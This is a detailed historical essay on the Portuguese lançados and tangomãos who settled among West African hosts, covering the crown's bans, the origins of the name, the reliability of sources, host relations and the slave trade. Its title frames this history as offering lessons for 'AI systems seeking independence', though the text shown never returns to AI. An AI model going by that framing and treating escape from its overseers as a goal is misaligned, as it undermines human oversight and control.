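# The lançados and tangomãos: Portuguese traders who settled in West African societies, and what their history implies for AI systems seeking independence

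## Who the lançados and tangomãos were

The lançados were Portuguese and Cape Verdean traders who settled among Africans on the Upper Guinea coast, the part of West Africa between the Senegal River and Sierra Leone, from the late fifteenth century onward. Portuguese writers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries also called them tangomãos (singular tangomão). They lived outside the control of the Portuguese crown and, for some years at least, in defiance of its orders. African rulers and nobles lodged and protected them. The settlers in turn handled these rulers' trade with ships from the Cape Verde islands and Portugal, and later with the French, English and Dutch. Many of the settlers married local women. Their descendants, whom historians call Luso-Africans, traded along the coast for about three centuries and continued to call themselves "Portuguese", regardless of their skin colour.

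The lançados and tangomãos bought and sold hides, ivory, wax, gold, kola nuts and cloth. From the Casamance River southward, they mainly traded in enslaved people. Gadecki (2014), in *Rola i funkcje lançados i tangomãos na przełomie XVI i XVII w*, a study of their part in the trade around 1600, cites a Cape Verdean merchant who estimated that three thousand slaves were sold each year at one port on the Rio Grande.

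### The coast and the king's monopoly

Africans ruled this whole coast in about 1500. Wolof kings held the land between the Senegal and the Gambia. Mali, the Mandinga empire that had reached from the mouth of the Gambia to the bend of the Niger in the fourteenth century, still existed but had declined. On the rivers farther south, the Cassanga, the Beafada and other peoples had their own rulers. In 1455 the Venetian Alvise Cadamosto, who sailed under the Portuguese flag, spent 28 days at the court of the Wolof lord of Cayor, just south of the Senegal. He watched subjects in loincloths crawl towards the lord, throwing sand over their own heads and backs. He noted that Christian visitors could come nearer the ruler's door than almost any of the lord's own people.

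The Portuguese had their base in the Cape Verde islands, about 500 kilometres off the coast of northern Senegal. They began to settle the islands of Santiago and Fogo in the 1460s. At first the crown gave the islanders privileges in the mainland trade. When it found that this trade was costing the treasury money, it cut back the privileges and confiscated smugglers' property.

The king was the largest merchant in this system. Only his agents could sell Fogo's cotton, which they exchanged for slaves and other goods at a floating trading post on the São Domingos River, now the Cacheu. In Lisbon, the crown leased out the right to collect its Cape Verdean revenues, and in 1507 an official had a man walk down the Rua Nova shouting for bids. Kings and popes had also forbidden selling iron to Africans because they feared Africans would make weapons from it. People could profit by breaking any of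 these rules. In *Tangomão*, the linguist Lang (2016) suspects that even the floating post, or the contractors who leased its trade, depended on lançados, whom the monopoly had made outlaws.

### Why men left

The best-supported motive for settling is smuggling. Cape Verdeans kept trading with the mainland after the crown restricted them, and according to Gadecki's reconstruction, some then moved ashore for good. There, no Portuguese officer could seize their goods, and living beside their suppliers let them buy on better terms than traders who visited twice a year. Other settlers were sailors who did not return to their ships and convicts whom Portuguese courts had banished to Africa. Gadecki adds that some slaves from Portuguese territories also joined them, gaining freedom from their masters.

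It is harder to establish how many of the lançados were New Christians, the Jews whom King Manuel I had forced into baptism in 1497 and their descendants. Historians commonly describe a good part of the lançados as New Christians fleeing the Inquisition. Lang writes that they were often Jews or converts, while Mark (1999), in *The Evolution of ‘Portuguese’ Identity*, writes only that some were Jews escaping religious persecution. Green, in *Masters of Difference*, a doctoral thesis on the Jewish presence in Cape Verde, objects that no document from the early sixteenth century places Jews among the lançados. He also rejects the older suggestion that the crown's measures against the lançados were covertly aimed at Jews.

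The chronology supports Green on the first generation. Portugal had no Inquisition before 1536, so nobody on the coast in 1510 was fleeing it. New Christians did face pressure on Santiago, where some of them held the revenue contracts. The town council complained of them in 1512, and in 1515 the king barred them from living on the island or passing through it once the current contract ended. Some may well have crossed to the mainland as a result, but that is a guess. Evidence of New Christian lançados is firmer for the later sixteenth century. In 1594 the Cape Verdean captain André Álvares d'Almada described João Ferreira, a lançado from the Portuguese town of Crato, as a man "of the nation", the usual phrase for a New Christian.

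### The royal orders of 1514 to 1520

According to Gadecki, royal scribes first mentioned settlers of this kind in the 1490s. Manuel I began to legislate against them in earnest in 1514, when he prohibited his subjects from becoming lançados. A 1517 decree stripped Christians in Guinea, the Portuguese name for this mainland, of all their property. According to Green, in 1518 the king made it a capital offence to live there and barred direct trade between the islands and the coast.

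Green takes the death penalty from two earlier historians, C. R. Boxer and Maria da Graça Garcia Nolasco da Silva. Lang, who cites the printed edition of the Cape Verdean documents, dates that year's order to 15 March 1518. He describes it more mildly, as an attempt to bring back the men who had "thrown themselves" among the Africans, and mentions no penalty. Both accounts could be true if the king summoned the men home and threatened those who stayed, or if he issued more than one order that year, but the date of the order is better established than the punishment.

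Whatever the king threatened in 1518 did not stop men from settling on the coast. On 13 January 1520 he wrote to his factor, the crown's commercial and fiscal agent on Santiago, that many of the white men who sailed from the island to trade were staying on the coast to become "tamguomããos", and that the treasury was losing money by it. He ordered that no pilot or any other man should embark for the mainland without leaving a deposit with the factor, who would return it only when the man came back. The rule also applied to grumetes, the African sailors and ship's hands who worked for the traders. This was a change of method. A judge on Santiago had no means of fetching a man he had condemned from the Gambia, but the factor could collect money from him before he sailed.

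Mark writes in his abstract that the crown formally discouraged the settlers "until the second decade of the sixteenth century", which does not fit easily with this sequence, because the bans came in that decade. His dating agrees with the last order in the series, that of 1520, if he means the end of the decade, but it conflicts with the orders if he means the beginning. The absence of new bans after 1520 does not amount to permission either. Lang says only that prosecution ended before the time of Almada and his fellow Cape Verdean André Donelha, who both knew the coast in the last decades of the century. By 1588 the crown was letting the settlers found a village of their own at Cacheu. Its hostility thus ended sometime between 1520 and the 1580s, and probably faded without any formal act.

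### The two names

*Lançado* is the past participle of the Portuguese verb *lançar*, to throw. It can describe a man thrown out by others or, from the reflexive verb, a man who has thrown himself into something. Modern writers choose whichever sense they prefer, outcast or adventurer. In the king's order of 1518 the word was still an adjective, describing men who were "lançados" with the Africans. It later became a noun. Lang takes the word to refer to the leap out of Portuguese territory. Lang also suggests, more speculatively, that it alluded to how the first settlers lived scattered over many African households, because *lançar* can also mean to spill a liquid.

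Tangomão is a much more obscure term, but the safer reading is that it was a synonym for lançado. Donelha treated it as one in 1625, writing that people gave the name to Portuguese who had thrown themselves into Guinea. Almada used a feminine form, tangomá, for African women who spoke Portuguese and served the lançados. Gadecki reads the same passage of Almada as describing hired helpers of both sexes, and finds the resulting distinction between lançados and tangomãos rather artificial.

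One explanation, from a 1988 historical dictionary of Cape Verde, is that "tangomãos" meant "tattooed men". The dictionary did not identify the language in which it meant this, and it described the tangomãos as African slavers, although the first of them were Portuguese and Cape Verdeans. The 2007 edition dropped the translation and proposed an Arabic root instead. Some Luso-Africans may well have had tattoos, but nothing links the custom to the word.

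A second explanation draws on a description of the West African coast that Valentim Fernandes compiled in Lisbon between 1507 and 1510. Fernandes wrote of a great shrine beyond Sierra Leone whose priests all came from one family, the *tangomãas*. The historian Jean Boulègue looked for the origin of the settlers' name in this priesthood. Gadecki leans toward the same explanation and suggests that the Portuguese used the word for men who had taken up African customs. Other scholars have thought the resemblance between the two words was a coincidence.

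Lang tries to account for both uses by deriving the word from the Arabic *tarjumān* (interpreter), which also produced the European word dragoman. The sounds match fairly well. Cairenes pronounce the Arabic *j* as a hard *g*, as in dragoman, and *-ão* is a regular Portuguese outcome for a final *-ān*. The main difficulty is the *r*, which moved forward in dragoman but was replaced in tangomão by an *n* or a nasal vowel. Lang admits this, and he also doubts whether Cairene speech had enough prestige in West Africa to explain the *g*.

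The word's meaning raises a larger problem, because no Portuguese writer used *tangomão* for a man whose job was simply to translate. They called such a man a *língua*, an *intérprete* or, using an African word, a *chalona*. Early lançados needed interpreters themselves, and relied on their African companions and their grumetes. Lang answers that the "interpreter" at African courts had long had a different role. When Mansa Musa of Mali visited Cairo in 1324, he spoke through an interpreter, although his Egyptian escort found his Arabic perfect. The traveller Ibn Battuta, who reached the court of Musa's brother in 1352, described a rich and powerful man, Dugha, whom he called the interpreter. Petitioners spoke to Dugha, who spoke to a second man, who spoke to the king, even when everyone present shared a language. The office kept the ruler at a distance and spared petitioners from blunders,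 and its holder took gifts from both sides. Lang proposes that African rulers gave the first lançados this old office, as go-betweens for a new set of foreigners, and that the Portuguese adopted the title without quite knowing what it meant. The priest in Fernandes's account did similar work, carrying the pilgrims' offerings and requests to the idol and keeping most of the offering.

Lang's argument is attractive, but no text shows an African ruler giving the title to a Portuguese. His best evidence for the office comes from inland Mali, a century and a half before the lançados. On the coast, Cadamosto reported no such official at Cayor, and Lang has to suppose that Cadamosto failed to recognise him. Fernandes described Portuguese living in the house of the Casamansa, the king of the Cassanga, where one would expect the title to appear, but he called them resident merchants and used *tangomãas*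 only for the priests. Lang acknowledges that he cannot verify every step. His derivation is the best argued of the three proposals, but it remains unproven. It appeals to historians because it would mean that Africans had given the tangomão, a stranger, a place that already existed in their society. That conclusion about the settlers' position needs evidence other than a disputed etymology.

### The witnesses and their interests

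Everything known about the lançados comes from people who had business with them or wanted to stop them. Gadecki counts several dozen royal documents between 1500 and 1640 and finds them formulaic and vague. It is often impossible to tell whether a scribe's description matched conditions on the coast. Kings wrote about the settlers when the Crown was losing money, so the royal documents always describe them as smugglers.

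Fernandes worked from the reports of sailors and earlier writers and passed on their misunderstandings, including the claim that the griots, the hereditary praise-singers of the Wolof and Mandinga, were black Jews without synagogues. Almada, who knew the coast at first hand, repeated the idea and added that they had large noses, and Francisco de Lemos Coelho repeated it again in 1684. Green argues that the Portuguese saw a group living apart from its neighbours and explained it with an idea they already had from home. When one of these authors calls somebody on the coast a Jew, the label may therefore be mistaken.

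Almada remains the most valuable witness. He came from Santiago, traded on the rivers himself and wrote a long treatise on them in 1594. As a merchant, he also had a grievance against the lançados, who were supplying the French and English, whom he called enemies. He complained that Portuguese traders had lost all the commerce as far as the Gambia. His account of how the earliest settlers lived is retrospective, written some eighty years after the orders of Manuel I.

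Donelha grew up on Santiago and made at least three voyages to the coast, in 1574, 1581 and 1585, but he finished his description only in 1625, forty years after the last of these. He had stayed in a tangomão village, and Lang thinks he owed much of his information to the tangomãos, which makes him the closest thing to an inside source. On the Gambia, though, he was pleased to buy through an African acquaintance at the price local people paid one another, which was quite different from what they charged the tangomãos.

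Lemos Coelho wrote two descriptions, in 1669 and 1684, partly to advise men who hoped to make a fortune in Guinea. He urged them to treat their African host well and to refuse the king nothing. His advice is good evidence of what experienced traders thought prudent, but weaker evidence of how most of them behaved. The Sieur de La Courbe, who travelled the coast in 1685 for the French Senegal company, reported that the "Portuguese" prayed to Allah among Muslims and brought out their rosaries in front of Europeans. The observation is perceptive, but La Courbe was a commercial rival and had a motive to discredit them.

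Some outsiders help to check these accounts. The English trader Richard Jobson, on the Gambia in the early 1620s, and the Dutchman Pieter van den Broecke, whose voyages began in 1605, both did business with the settlers and confirm that the settlers traded widely. Jobson's harsher remarks may partly reflect clashes between English and "Portuguese" traders in 1588 and 1619. The most serious gap is in African sources. Gadecki notes that almost none survive apart from ivory carvings, so the people who lodged the lançados, married them and decided what to call them have left no written opinion of them.

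### How many there were

No one counted the lançados. In 1520 the king complained of "many", but he relied on informants and had a monopoly to defend. Gadecki concludes that the group grew considerably within 80 to 100 years of its start, mainly through the children of settlers and African women, who inherited their fathers' position, but gives no figure. The few figures that exist are local and late. In 1635 the Portuguese captain Francisco Perez de Carvalho found twenty "Portuguese" on the Gambia, most of whom he described as creoles and mulattos. In 1686 Spanish Capuchin missionaries reported up to 600 Christians at the port of Bissau, a total that combined whites, slaves and the mixed population they called *tongomas* or creoles.

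These figures suggest settlements of a few dozen to a few hundred people among African populations many times larger. Any total for the whole coast, or any percentage of New Christians, would be invented. The settlers were too few to hold their ground by force in the early decades. Very few European women joined them, so every later generation had African mothers or grandmothers.

The king had meanwhile done what he could to cut them off. By law, a lançado in 1520 had lost his property and his right to live where he did, and he perhaps faced death if he went home. He also had no legal claim on a home society, meaning a state and people of origin that a group can call on for goods, recruits, law and protection. In practice he may have been less isolated, since ships from Santiago kept coming. Yet a century and a half later, people on this coast with several generations of African ancestry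 were still telling Europeans that they were Portuguese. Did people who survived without a home society usually give up their separate identity?

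## How a trader survived under African hosts

A man who left his ship on this coast in 1520 had broken his own king's law and had no countrymen near enough to help him. To survive, he needed an African of some standing to take him in. The historian George Brooks named his 1993 book, *Landlords and Strangers*, after the two parties to this arrangement. The landlord was a noble or ruler who lodged the foreigner, protected him and answered for his conduct. The stranger gave him gifts and trade in return.

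Almada, the main witness to this arrangement, came from a slave-owning family and traded on these rivers between the 1560s and the 1580s. His translator, P. E. H. Hair, usually calls the lançados "adventurers" in *Brief treatise on the rivers of Guinea. Part 1* (1984) because the English word can be used in either admiration or blame.

### In a noble's house

Almada looked back on the first lançados as men who lived apart from one another. Each lodged with a noble in an African village, about a league and a half (some eight kilometres) from the next Portuguese. In the passage Lang quotes, they lived under the *palavra e guarda* of their hosts. *Palavra* means a man's word, so the host had pledged himself for his guest. *Guarda* can mean protecting a man or watching him, and the hosts did both. The hosts' relatives helped keep the trader safe, but Almada adds that the hosts harassed their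 guests a good deal.

Traders who lived alone like this each got more goods and paid less for them. Almada reported that once the settlers had gathered in fortified villages of their own, they paid more than before for slaves and everything else. Prices probably rose because the settlers were now bidding against one another, whereas a Portuguese living alone in a noble's house had no other foreigner bidding against him.

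By the later sixteenth century a looser version of the arrangement existed at Joala (modern Joal), a port in the Serer kingdom of Sine, south of the headland of Cape Verde. The lançados there lived in an African village under the care of a governor the king had appointed. They hid their trading launches in a branch of a small river behind the houses when Portuguese galliots (small war galleys) or ships from Santiago came past. The king was thus sheltering them from their own countrymen. Almada resented these men but described the place as healthy, beautiful and safe.

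The trader gave gifts to stay safe. Kings on this stretch of coast had an officer, the *alcaide*, who collected gifts from the Portuguese and bought the goods that the king wanted. Jean Boulègue, whose notes on the early chapters appear in *Brief treatise on the rivers of Guinea. Part 2* (1984), points out that *alcaide* is a Portuguese title and that the Atlantic trade had created the office. A merchant who went up the Gambia for gold gave presents to two weighing officers, one for each bank, and to two *farims*, the great Mandinga overlords of the upper river. Almada calls these payments gifts and gives no figure for them, but a trader who had sailed 120 leagues up a river could hardly have withheld them.

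The king of Saloum, whose lands ran along the north bank of the Gambia, showed his goodwill to the Portuguese at meals. He would take a mouthful or two in front of his nobles out of politeness, then withdraw to an inner room and call in his Portuguese visitors to eat with him. The kings of Saloum liked to repeat that their people called them "the Father of the Whites". One of them, Lagatir Balhana, sent for his heir when he knew he was dying and begged him to treat the whites well, warning that otherwise he would have to come back from the dead and call him to account. Boulègue uses the kingdom's dynastic lists to date Lagatir Balhana's reign to about 1551 to 1560.

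The story is flattering to the Portuguese, who may have embellished it. It also points to a weakness in their position, since a ruler's protection might end when he died. Almada recalled that a king named Nhogor, in the country around Cape Verde, had been a great friend of the Santiago merchants, who sent him many ships each year with horses and other goods. His successor, a strict Muslim who lived far inland, did not pay reliably and welcomed the French, and the islanders gave up the trade.

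Hosts sometimes helped traders outside their own territory. The Falupos, who lived at the mouth of the Cacheu River, used to kill any Portuguese they captured from wrecked ships. By the time Almada wrote, Portuguese were living among the neighbouring Buramos, who understood the Falupos' speech. The Buramos went to the Falupos' country and bought the captives back.

### What the host gained

The first thing a host gained was more trade. Almada claimed that when Africans alone supplied the French around the port of Ale, near Cape Verde, the ships took at most six or seven thousand hides a year. With lançados collecting goods along the rivers and overland, he wrote, the French and English were taking more than sixty thousand cowhides a year, as well as ivory, wax, gum, gold and ambergris. He wanted the crown to act against the lançados, so he had reason to inflate the second figure and shrink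 the first. More foreign ships were also calling, which would have raised sales even without the lançados.

He claimed the difference arose because Africans had no skill in fetching goods from more than a few leagues inland, but his own book describes Mandinga merchants who brought gold to the Gambia in caravans, on journeys of over six months, and carried scales with inlaid silver arms. The lançados' advantage was more probably that they knew what European captains wanted and could have a cargo waiting for them.

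Lang adds a political reason for taking in a foreigner to deal with the ships on the ruler's behalf. A kinsman or vassal who did this work might grow rich enough to challenge the ruler, whereas a lançado depended entirely on the ruler's goodwill and so could safely be trusted with it. *Africa and the wider world*, a survey of Portuguese creole communities, provides some support for this reasoning. It describes a recurring pattern in African politics in which a strong man attracted clients by distributing slaves, plunder or imported luxuries, and could end up founding a state. A man who controlled the ships' cargoes would have had such luxuries to distribute.

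No ruler left a statement of such a motive. Lang's best evidence is that rulers were very displeased when the lançados moved from their courts to villages by the water, which suggests that the rulers valued having them close and under watch. Rulers also did not leave foreign trade entirely to foreigners. Almada met Africans in the seaports near Cape Verde who spoke very good French and had been to France many times. The governor of the port of Ale, who also ran the king's treasury, had sent some men to England to learn English. A lançado was therefore useful to his host but replaceable, and the host could remind him of that when they negotiated.

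The lançado in turn got lodging, protection and a place close to his suppliers. He had to bargain with ship captains for prices that kept his host's favour and still left him a profit. The captains were at first Portuguese, and later French, Dutch and English as well.

### Marriage, children and a dead man's goods

Marriage tied a trader to the country more firmly than lodging did. Lançados married into free African families, according to *Africa and the wider world*. A free wife had relatives who were known in the district and could speak for her husband when he was in trouble, while a slave woman had no family there to help him.

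A trader could also afford to marry. Almada wrote that throughout Guinea the man made the marriage payment and the woman brought no dowry. The husband gave slaves, cows and other goods to her father or her father's brother, and the amount rose with the rank of the families. He could take as many wives as he could pay for and support. If the couple divorced, the father returned what he had received and the woman was free to do as she liked. Because a divorce meant giving back the slaves and cattle, the father had a reason to want the marriage to last. In his account of these payments, Almada does not mention husbands receiving land or office.

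The rules of royal succession help explain why a king could safely give his daughter to a foreigner. Almada reported that among the Wolof, the Serer and the Mandinga, the throne passed to the sons of the king's sisters, not to his own sons. A daughter's children by a lançado therefore had no claim through her, whereas a foreigner who married the king's sister could have fathered a king.

Practice was less tidy than the rule. According to the oral tradition that Boulègue summarises, one sixteenth-century king of Cayor wanted to be succeeded by Mamalik, who was both his grandson and his nephew. This would have joined the mother's line to the father's.

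Almada states the rule of descent through women for kings only. If ordinary families on the coast also followed it, a lançado's children belonged to their mother's kin and had from birth the relatives, village and protection that their father had to bargain for. Lang observes that this second generation must have spoken at least their mothers' languages and that of the district where they lived, and that this contributed greatly to their success.

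We know much less about what happened to a trader's goods when he died. Manuel I's decree of 1517 had stripped him of his property, so no heir in Portugal could lawfully claim it. The goods were in an African village, where the host and the king were best placed to take them. Almada describes royal inheritance and funerals at length in his chapters on Saloum and its neighbours, but gives no rule there for a foreigner's estate. Some of the goods probably reached the trader's children, who could hardly have taken over his position in the trade without any stock.

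### Tangomás and grumetes

Probably few of the first lançados knew an African language when they arrived, so they depended on the tangomás and grumetes who interpreted for them. In the passage on the tangomás that Lang quotes, Almada adds that many Beafada men on the Rio Grande also spoke Portuguese and dressed in the Portuguese way.

Almada's verb for the women's work, *servir*, makes them sound like servants. Havik (2022), in *Creolization and Empire*, calls the tungumás (his spelling) free African women traders and counts them, like the lançados, among the groups who moved through the region by making alliances with African rulers. The two descriptions are compatible, since a woman might keep a man's house and also trade, and Almada, an outsider to these households, may have noticed only the housekeeping. Her position was stronger than a servant's, because a newcomer who relied on her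 to translate could not check what she told either side. Some women of these communities later headed their own trading houses.

The grumetes did similar work on the water. Cape Verdean shipowners already employed creole-speaking African sailors between Santiago and the mainland. Lang reasons that a Portuguese sailor who stayed ashore had to bring a few of them, and that this is why the king's order of 1520 required a deposit for grumetes too. Grumetes later crewed the lançados' own boats along the coast and up the rivers. Wolof speakers came to use one word, *lapto*, for both a deckhand and an interpreter.

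According to La Courbe's account of 1685, the French company on the Senegal hired free Africans as sailors for one bar of iron a month each. Most of them did not understand French, so the company had an African interpreter give them orders. According to Donelha, Portuguese traders going up the Gambia a century earlier also took two African interpreters aboard at the river's mouth.

According to *Africa and the wider world*, the lançados acquired slaves and also attracted free clients, the grumetes, from the surrounding peoples. A grumete could leave and had family nearby, so the lançado had to keep him content, much as he had to keep his host content.

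### Goods, prices and the people sold

The lançados traded between African regions as well as with Europe. Buyers around Cape Verde and in Sine wanted horses, wine, Breton cloth, Indian beads and silver coins, which they melted down for rings and chains. The most valued import on the Gambia was cola, a bitter nut that people chewed all day and took for headaches. It grew in quantity only in the region of Sierra Leone and came in long baskets of up to two thousand nuts. Almada wrote that people on the Gambia would give cloth, slaves or gold for it.

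The settlers at Joala sent iron from the French and English ships to associates on the São Domingos River and the Rio Grande, who sent back goods for the ships. A lançado therefore needed contacts under several rulers.

The buyers knew what they wanted. In 1578 Almada sold copper bracelets to the gold caravan on the upper Gambia at 1,440 for a pound of gold, and he doubted that anyone made much profit on them. About a thousand of his bracelets had broken, so he offered the captain of the caravan's guard two broken ones for the price of one good one. The captain answered that he would not take even ten, because people bought bracelets to wear.

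Much of the trade was in people, and Almada described how they were enslaved. Some were prisoners of war, and others had lost a court case. Where there were no witnesses, a judge might order the parties to lick a red-hot iron three times, or to take a pebble out of a pot of boiling water three times. Anyone the water scalded lost the case and had to pay, and men often became slaves this way, along with their whole lineage. Courts in Saloum sold people convicted of witchcraft together with their relatives down to the fourth generation. A commoner became a slave merely for swearing an oath reserved for the king and nobles.

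Other victims had not been accused of anything. Mandinga crews from the Gambia went down the coast in large war canoes and seized groups of Arriatas and Falupos who were sitting on the beaches eating fish or oysters. During a famine caused by locusts in Nhogor's reign, a slave cost half a measure of grain or beans, and mothers exchanged their nursing children for food so that the children at least would live.

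Kidnapping was so common on the Gambia that a rule forbade Christians to buy people whom the sellers had stolen. Almada reports that when Portuguese buyers refused such captives, the sellers sometimes killed them on the spot to hide the theft. He expressed no doubts about buying captives who had not been stolen, but he wondered whether it would have been better to buy the stolen ones too, since they would then have been baptized. He said he was not competent to decide.

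The traders' demand for captives also helped cause the raids that supplied them. In 1575 the king of Saloum attacked the land of a neighbouring Wolof king to pay a debt he owed Almada. He returned with a large quantity of booty, though Almada does not say whether it included people. A merchant who gave a king credit could therefore set off a raid without taking part in it.

He gives the price of a slave only by comparison. In earlier days on the Gambia, a buyer with five or six different kinds of goods could get a slave whom five cruzados in good coin would not have bought. Now everything was expensive, and he blamed the whites. The lançados and their descendants also went inland to buy captives themselves. In a 1686 protest against the slave trade, cited by Lang, the Capuchins at Cacheu said that the country's creole Christians did the most to go inland and buy them.

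### João Ferreira of Crato

According to Almada, the New Christian João Ferreira worked from Casão, the chief trading port on the Gambia, sixty leagues upriver. The local lord, whom the Portuguese called the duke of Casão, sent him with an escort to the court of the Grand Fula, who ruled a large state in the Senegal valley that Boulègue identifies as Fuuta Tooro. Ferreira married one of the ruler's daughters, and they had a daughter. When he wanted to return to the seaports, his father-in-law let him take "her" with him. In the English translation, "her" could mean his wife or his child, but Lang takes it to mean his wife.

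Almada does not explain why the duke sent Ferreira, though his chapters on the Gambia suggest a motive. The Mandinga stored their salt a league from Casão before sending it overland as far as the Grand Fula's country. Salt was the most valuable commodity there, and only the king and the lords could afford it, paying in gold, slaves and fine cloth. Ferreira was travelling to a court that already traded with Casão.

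He sent ivory from the interior to the Senegal River. Sloops from the English ships anchored near Cape Verde collected it there and also landed iron bars at Joala.

His career complicates Lang's argument about safe foreigners. Boulègue reports Donelha's explanation that the title "duke" meant its holder ranked next after the king of Saloum. If so, the duke was the sort of vassal that, in Lang's account, a king would not want in charge of foreign trade. Yet the duke had a foreigner of his own and had used him to reach the court of a powerful inland ruler. A lançado could therefore be useful to someone who might seize a throne, even though he could not easily seize one himself.

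Africans called Ferreira *Ganagoga*. Almada wrote that this meant "a man who speaks all languages" in Beafada, and that Ferreira did speak them all. Boulègue suspects that the name was a corruption of "synagogue". Almada's explanation seems better, since it fits Ferreira's work and Almada knew the coast. The Beafada lived well south of the Gambia, so Ferreira had perhaps traded among them first. Boulègue also finds Ganagoga in the account of Rainolds, an English trader who was on the coast in 1591, and in an anonymous Spanish document from the early seventeenth century.

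According to Wikipedia's *Ganagoga* article, Ferreira converted to Islam at the Grand Fula's court. This is doubtful because Almada doesn't mention it. He regularly noted which African kings abstained from wine and pork, and he disapproved of Ferreira's dealings with the English, so he would very likely have mentioned the conversion if he had known of it.

### Advice for newcomers, and the limits of their freedom

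Ninety years after Almada, Lemos Coelho still advised newcomers to find a host. According to *"Description of the Coast of Guinea" republished* (2007), his second description of the coast dates from 1684 or a little earlier and survives in a copy made just after 1700. By the time he wrote it, most lançados had long since moved to villages of their own, but he described the older practice of living with a host as one a man could still choose.

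The host, he wrote, would always be a noble of the country. The newcomer should treat this man well, refuse nothing to the king or his officers, visit the rulers, and keep them company in their mourning and at their feasts. A newcomer who did this would live in affection and peace wherever he settled, according to the passage that Lang quotes.

To follow the advice about mourning, a trader had to do more than make a polite visit. In Saloum, Almada wrote, a wake lasted for days, and those who came brought food. The family gathered provisions for a second wake a year later, which ended with a great feast and dancing that they called "removing the grief". A foreigner who attended all of this gave up time and goods, and people saw him do so. The rule never to refuse the king anything was riskier because it set no limit on what a king might ask. The trader had to trust that the king would prefer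 a prosperous foreigner next year to a ruined one now. In this passage, Lemos Coelho mentions no court where a trader could complain if that trust proved mistaken.

A lançado also had no land that he could defend as his own. He lived in his host's house or in a village ruled by a king's governor. In Angola, by contrast, the Portuguese took extensive territory by force after 1575 and ruled a large subject population, as *Africa and the wider world* recounts. The islanders of Santiago wanted a colony on the mainland, and in 1581 Almada went to Portugal and Spain to ask that they be allowed to settle in Sierra Leone. The crown refused, fearing that the whole island would empty.

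The lançados could not have taken land by force either. The Mandinga of the lower Gambia captured French launches and some Portuguese ships using canoes with thick wooden screens at the prow that stopped musket balls. In a fight at Casão, the Mandinga shot the Portuguese with arrows so poisonous that by evening the limbs of the dead came away when the survivors tried to lift the bodies, so the survivors dug graves beside the corpses and pushed them in.

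A lançado's best protection against a bad host was the chance to move to another. Almada counted a king for every twenty leagues of the Gambia. Each had his own reasons to want trade, so a man with goods, languages and a few loyal grumetes could try the next one. But other men were ready to take the trader's place. Africans on the Gambia had killed whites and seen more arrive, and people there told Almada that whites were as persistent as flies, which keep coming to milk even when one has fallen in and died.

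To move on, a trader also needed an open route. At the mouth of the Casamance, the local peoples went to war with the king upstream, blocked the entrance with canoes and took several Portuguese ships. More than twenty-five years later, no ship had entered that way again, and Portuguese traders reached the king's country by the São Domingos River instead.

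## The view that they were absorbed

A group is absorbed when its descendants and their neighbours no longer see any difference between them. There are good reasons to expect this of the lançados. They depended on African hosts for their safety, their children grew up among African kin, and their own king had outlawed them. On this view, they survived by giving up their Portuguese identity. Some contemporaries thought a man could do this within his own lifetime.

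### Scarred men without confession

The most vivid description dates from 1605 and comes from Fernão Guerreiro, a Jesuit who stayed in Portugal and published news from his order's missions overseas. The Jesuits had just sent their first mission to this coast, led by Baltasar Barreira, who landed on Santiago in July 1604 and reached the mainland the following January. *Jesuit Documents on the Guinea of Cape Verde* (Teixeira da Mota and Hair 1989) includes Guerreiro's chapters on the coast in English.

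Guerreiro wrote that the tangomãos were Portuguese by nation and Christian by baptism but lived as if they were neither. By his account, many went naked. They cut their whole bodies with an iron blade until they bled, then rubbed the cuts with plant juices so that the scars formed the shapes of lizards, snakes and other creatures. They went twenty or thirty years without going to confession and gave no thought to the afterlife.

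Guerreiro also reported that women in the kingdom of Ale, near Cape Verde, cut patterns into their faces and bodies before they married, because people there thought the patterns elegant. A Portuguese trader who scarred himself was therefore adopting something his neighbours may well have admired. The scarring is the best contemporary evidence for absorption, because a trader could not remove the scars, even when a ship arrived from Lisbon.

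Guerreiro gave two more examples, both of whole settlements. Bento Correa da Silva, from the Portuguese island of São Tomé, had settled with his brother, other relatives and friends on a river just south of Cape Verga, in what is now Guinea. Their village grew to 3,000 people, some 500 of them Portuguese. They had nobody to teach them or give them the sacraments, and Guerreiro wrote that all of them lived and died like heathens. The settlers at Cacheu had a church, but he thought them "no more than Christians in name".

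Guerreiro himself gave another explanation for the missing confessions. A tangomão in the interior had no priest to confess to, and he could not count on finding one even in the settlements with churches. The Jesuits did little to change this. Of the three priests who landed in 1604, one died within weeks and another late in 1605, which left Barreira as the mission's only priest until a second party arrived in 1607. Twenty years without confession may therefore reflect the supply of priests more than the settlers' beliefs. Some tangomãos who visited Santiago did confess to the Jesuits there, which they would hardly have done if they had stopped thinking of themselves as Christians.

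Lopes Soares de Albergaria had described a much more devout Cacheu in about 1595. He wrote that its people had built a fine church with a two-storey house for the clergy. In some years 600 people, white and black, made their Lenten confessions there, and a charitable brotherhood looked after the poor and sent generous alms to Santiago. Albergaria was arguing for a Jesuit college on Santiago, so he had reason to make the mainland look promising. He may have inflated the number of confessions, but he would have been foolish to invent a large building, because any trader on the river could have told his readers that it did not exist.

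The settlers' use of African rites is also weaker evidence of absorption than it looks. Guerreiro wrote that diviners from the mainland told sick people on Santiago that witches were eating their bodies and had hidden their souls, and offered to bring the souls back for a good fee. Many whites believed them. Santiago had a governor, a bishopric and a cathedral chapter, and nobody supposed that its white residents had stopped being Portuguese. A settler on the Gambia who paid a diviner was doing what white residents of Santiago also did.

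### What the missionaries and officials wanted

In July 1604, before he had seen the mainland, Barreira wrote that he hoped to send such good news of its kings' readiness to convert that his superiors would let the mission stay. Martins (2014), in *As cartas do Padre Baltasar Barreira*, a study of 21 letters he wrote between 1604 and 1612, notes that this optimism faded as his companions died and he met competition from Muslim missionaries. The introduction to Teixeira da Mota and Hair adds that Jesuits had instructions to write edifying reports and that Barreira was good at it, so Guerreiro hardly needed to edit him.

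In his chapters, Guerreiro argues for sending more priests. He describes Africans who would gladly accept the faith and Portuguese traders who had almost lost it, and in both cases he blames the lack of clergy. The worse the scarred tangomãos looked, the more they helped his case. This does not mean he invented them, but it may explain why he wrote of "many" such men and gave no number or name.

He also had slavery in mind, because the description comes in the middle of a passage about the Jesuits on Santiago, who were helping to free people whom traders had wrongly enslaved. Guerreiro complained that the tangomãos bought captives wherever they could without asking how they had lost their freedom. It was convenient to blame men who were hardly Christian any more, since the merchants of Santiago bought the same captives from them. Barreira himself was in no position to be strict. According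 to Martins, he had taken an active part in the slave trade in Angola, where he had also been a military leader in the war against the Ngola, the local African king.

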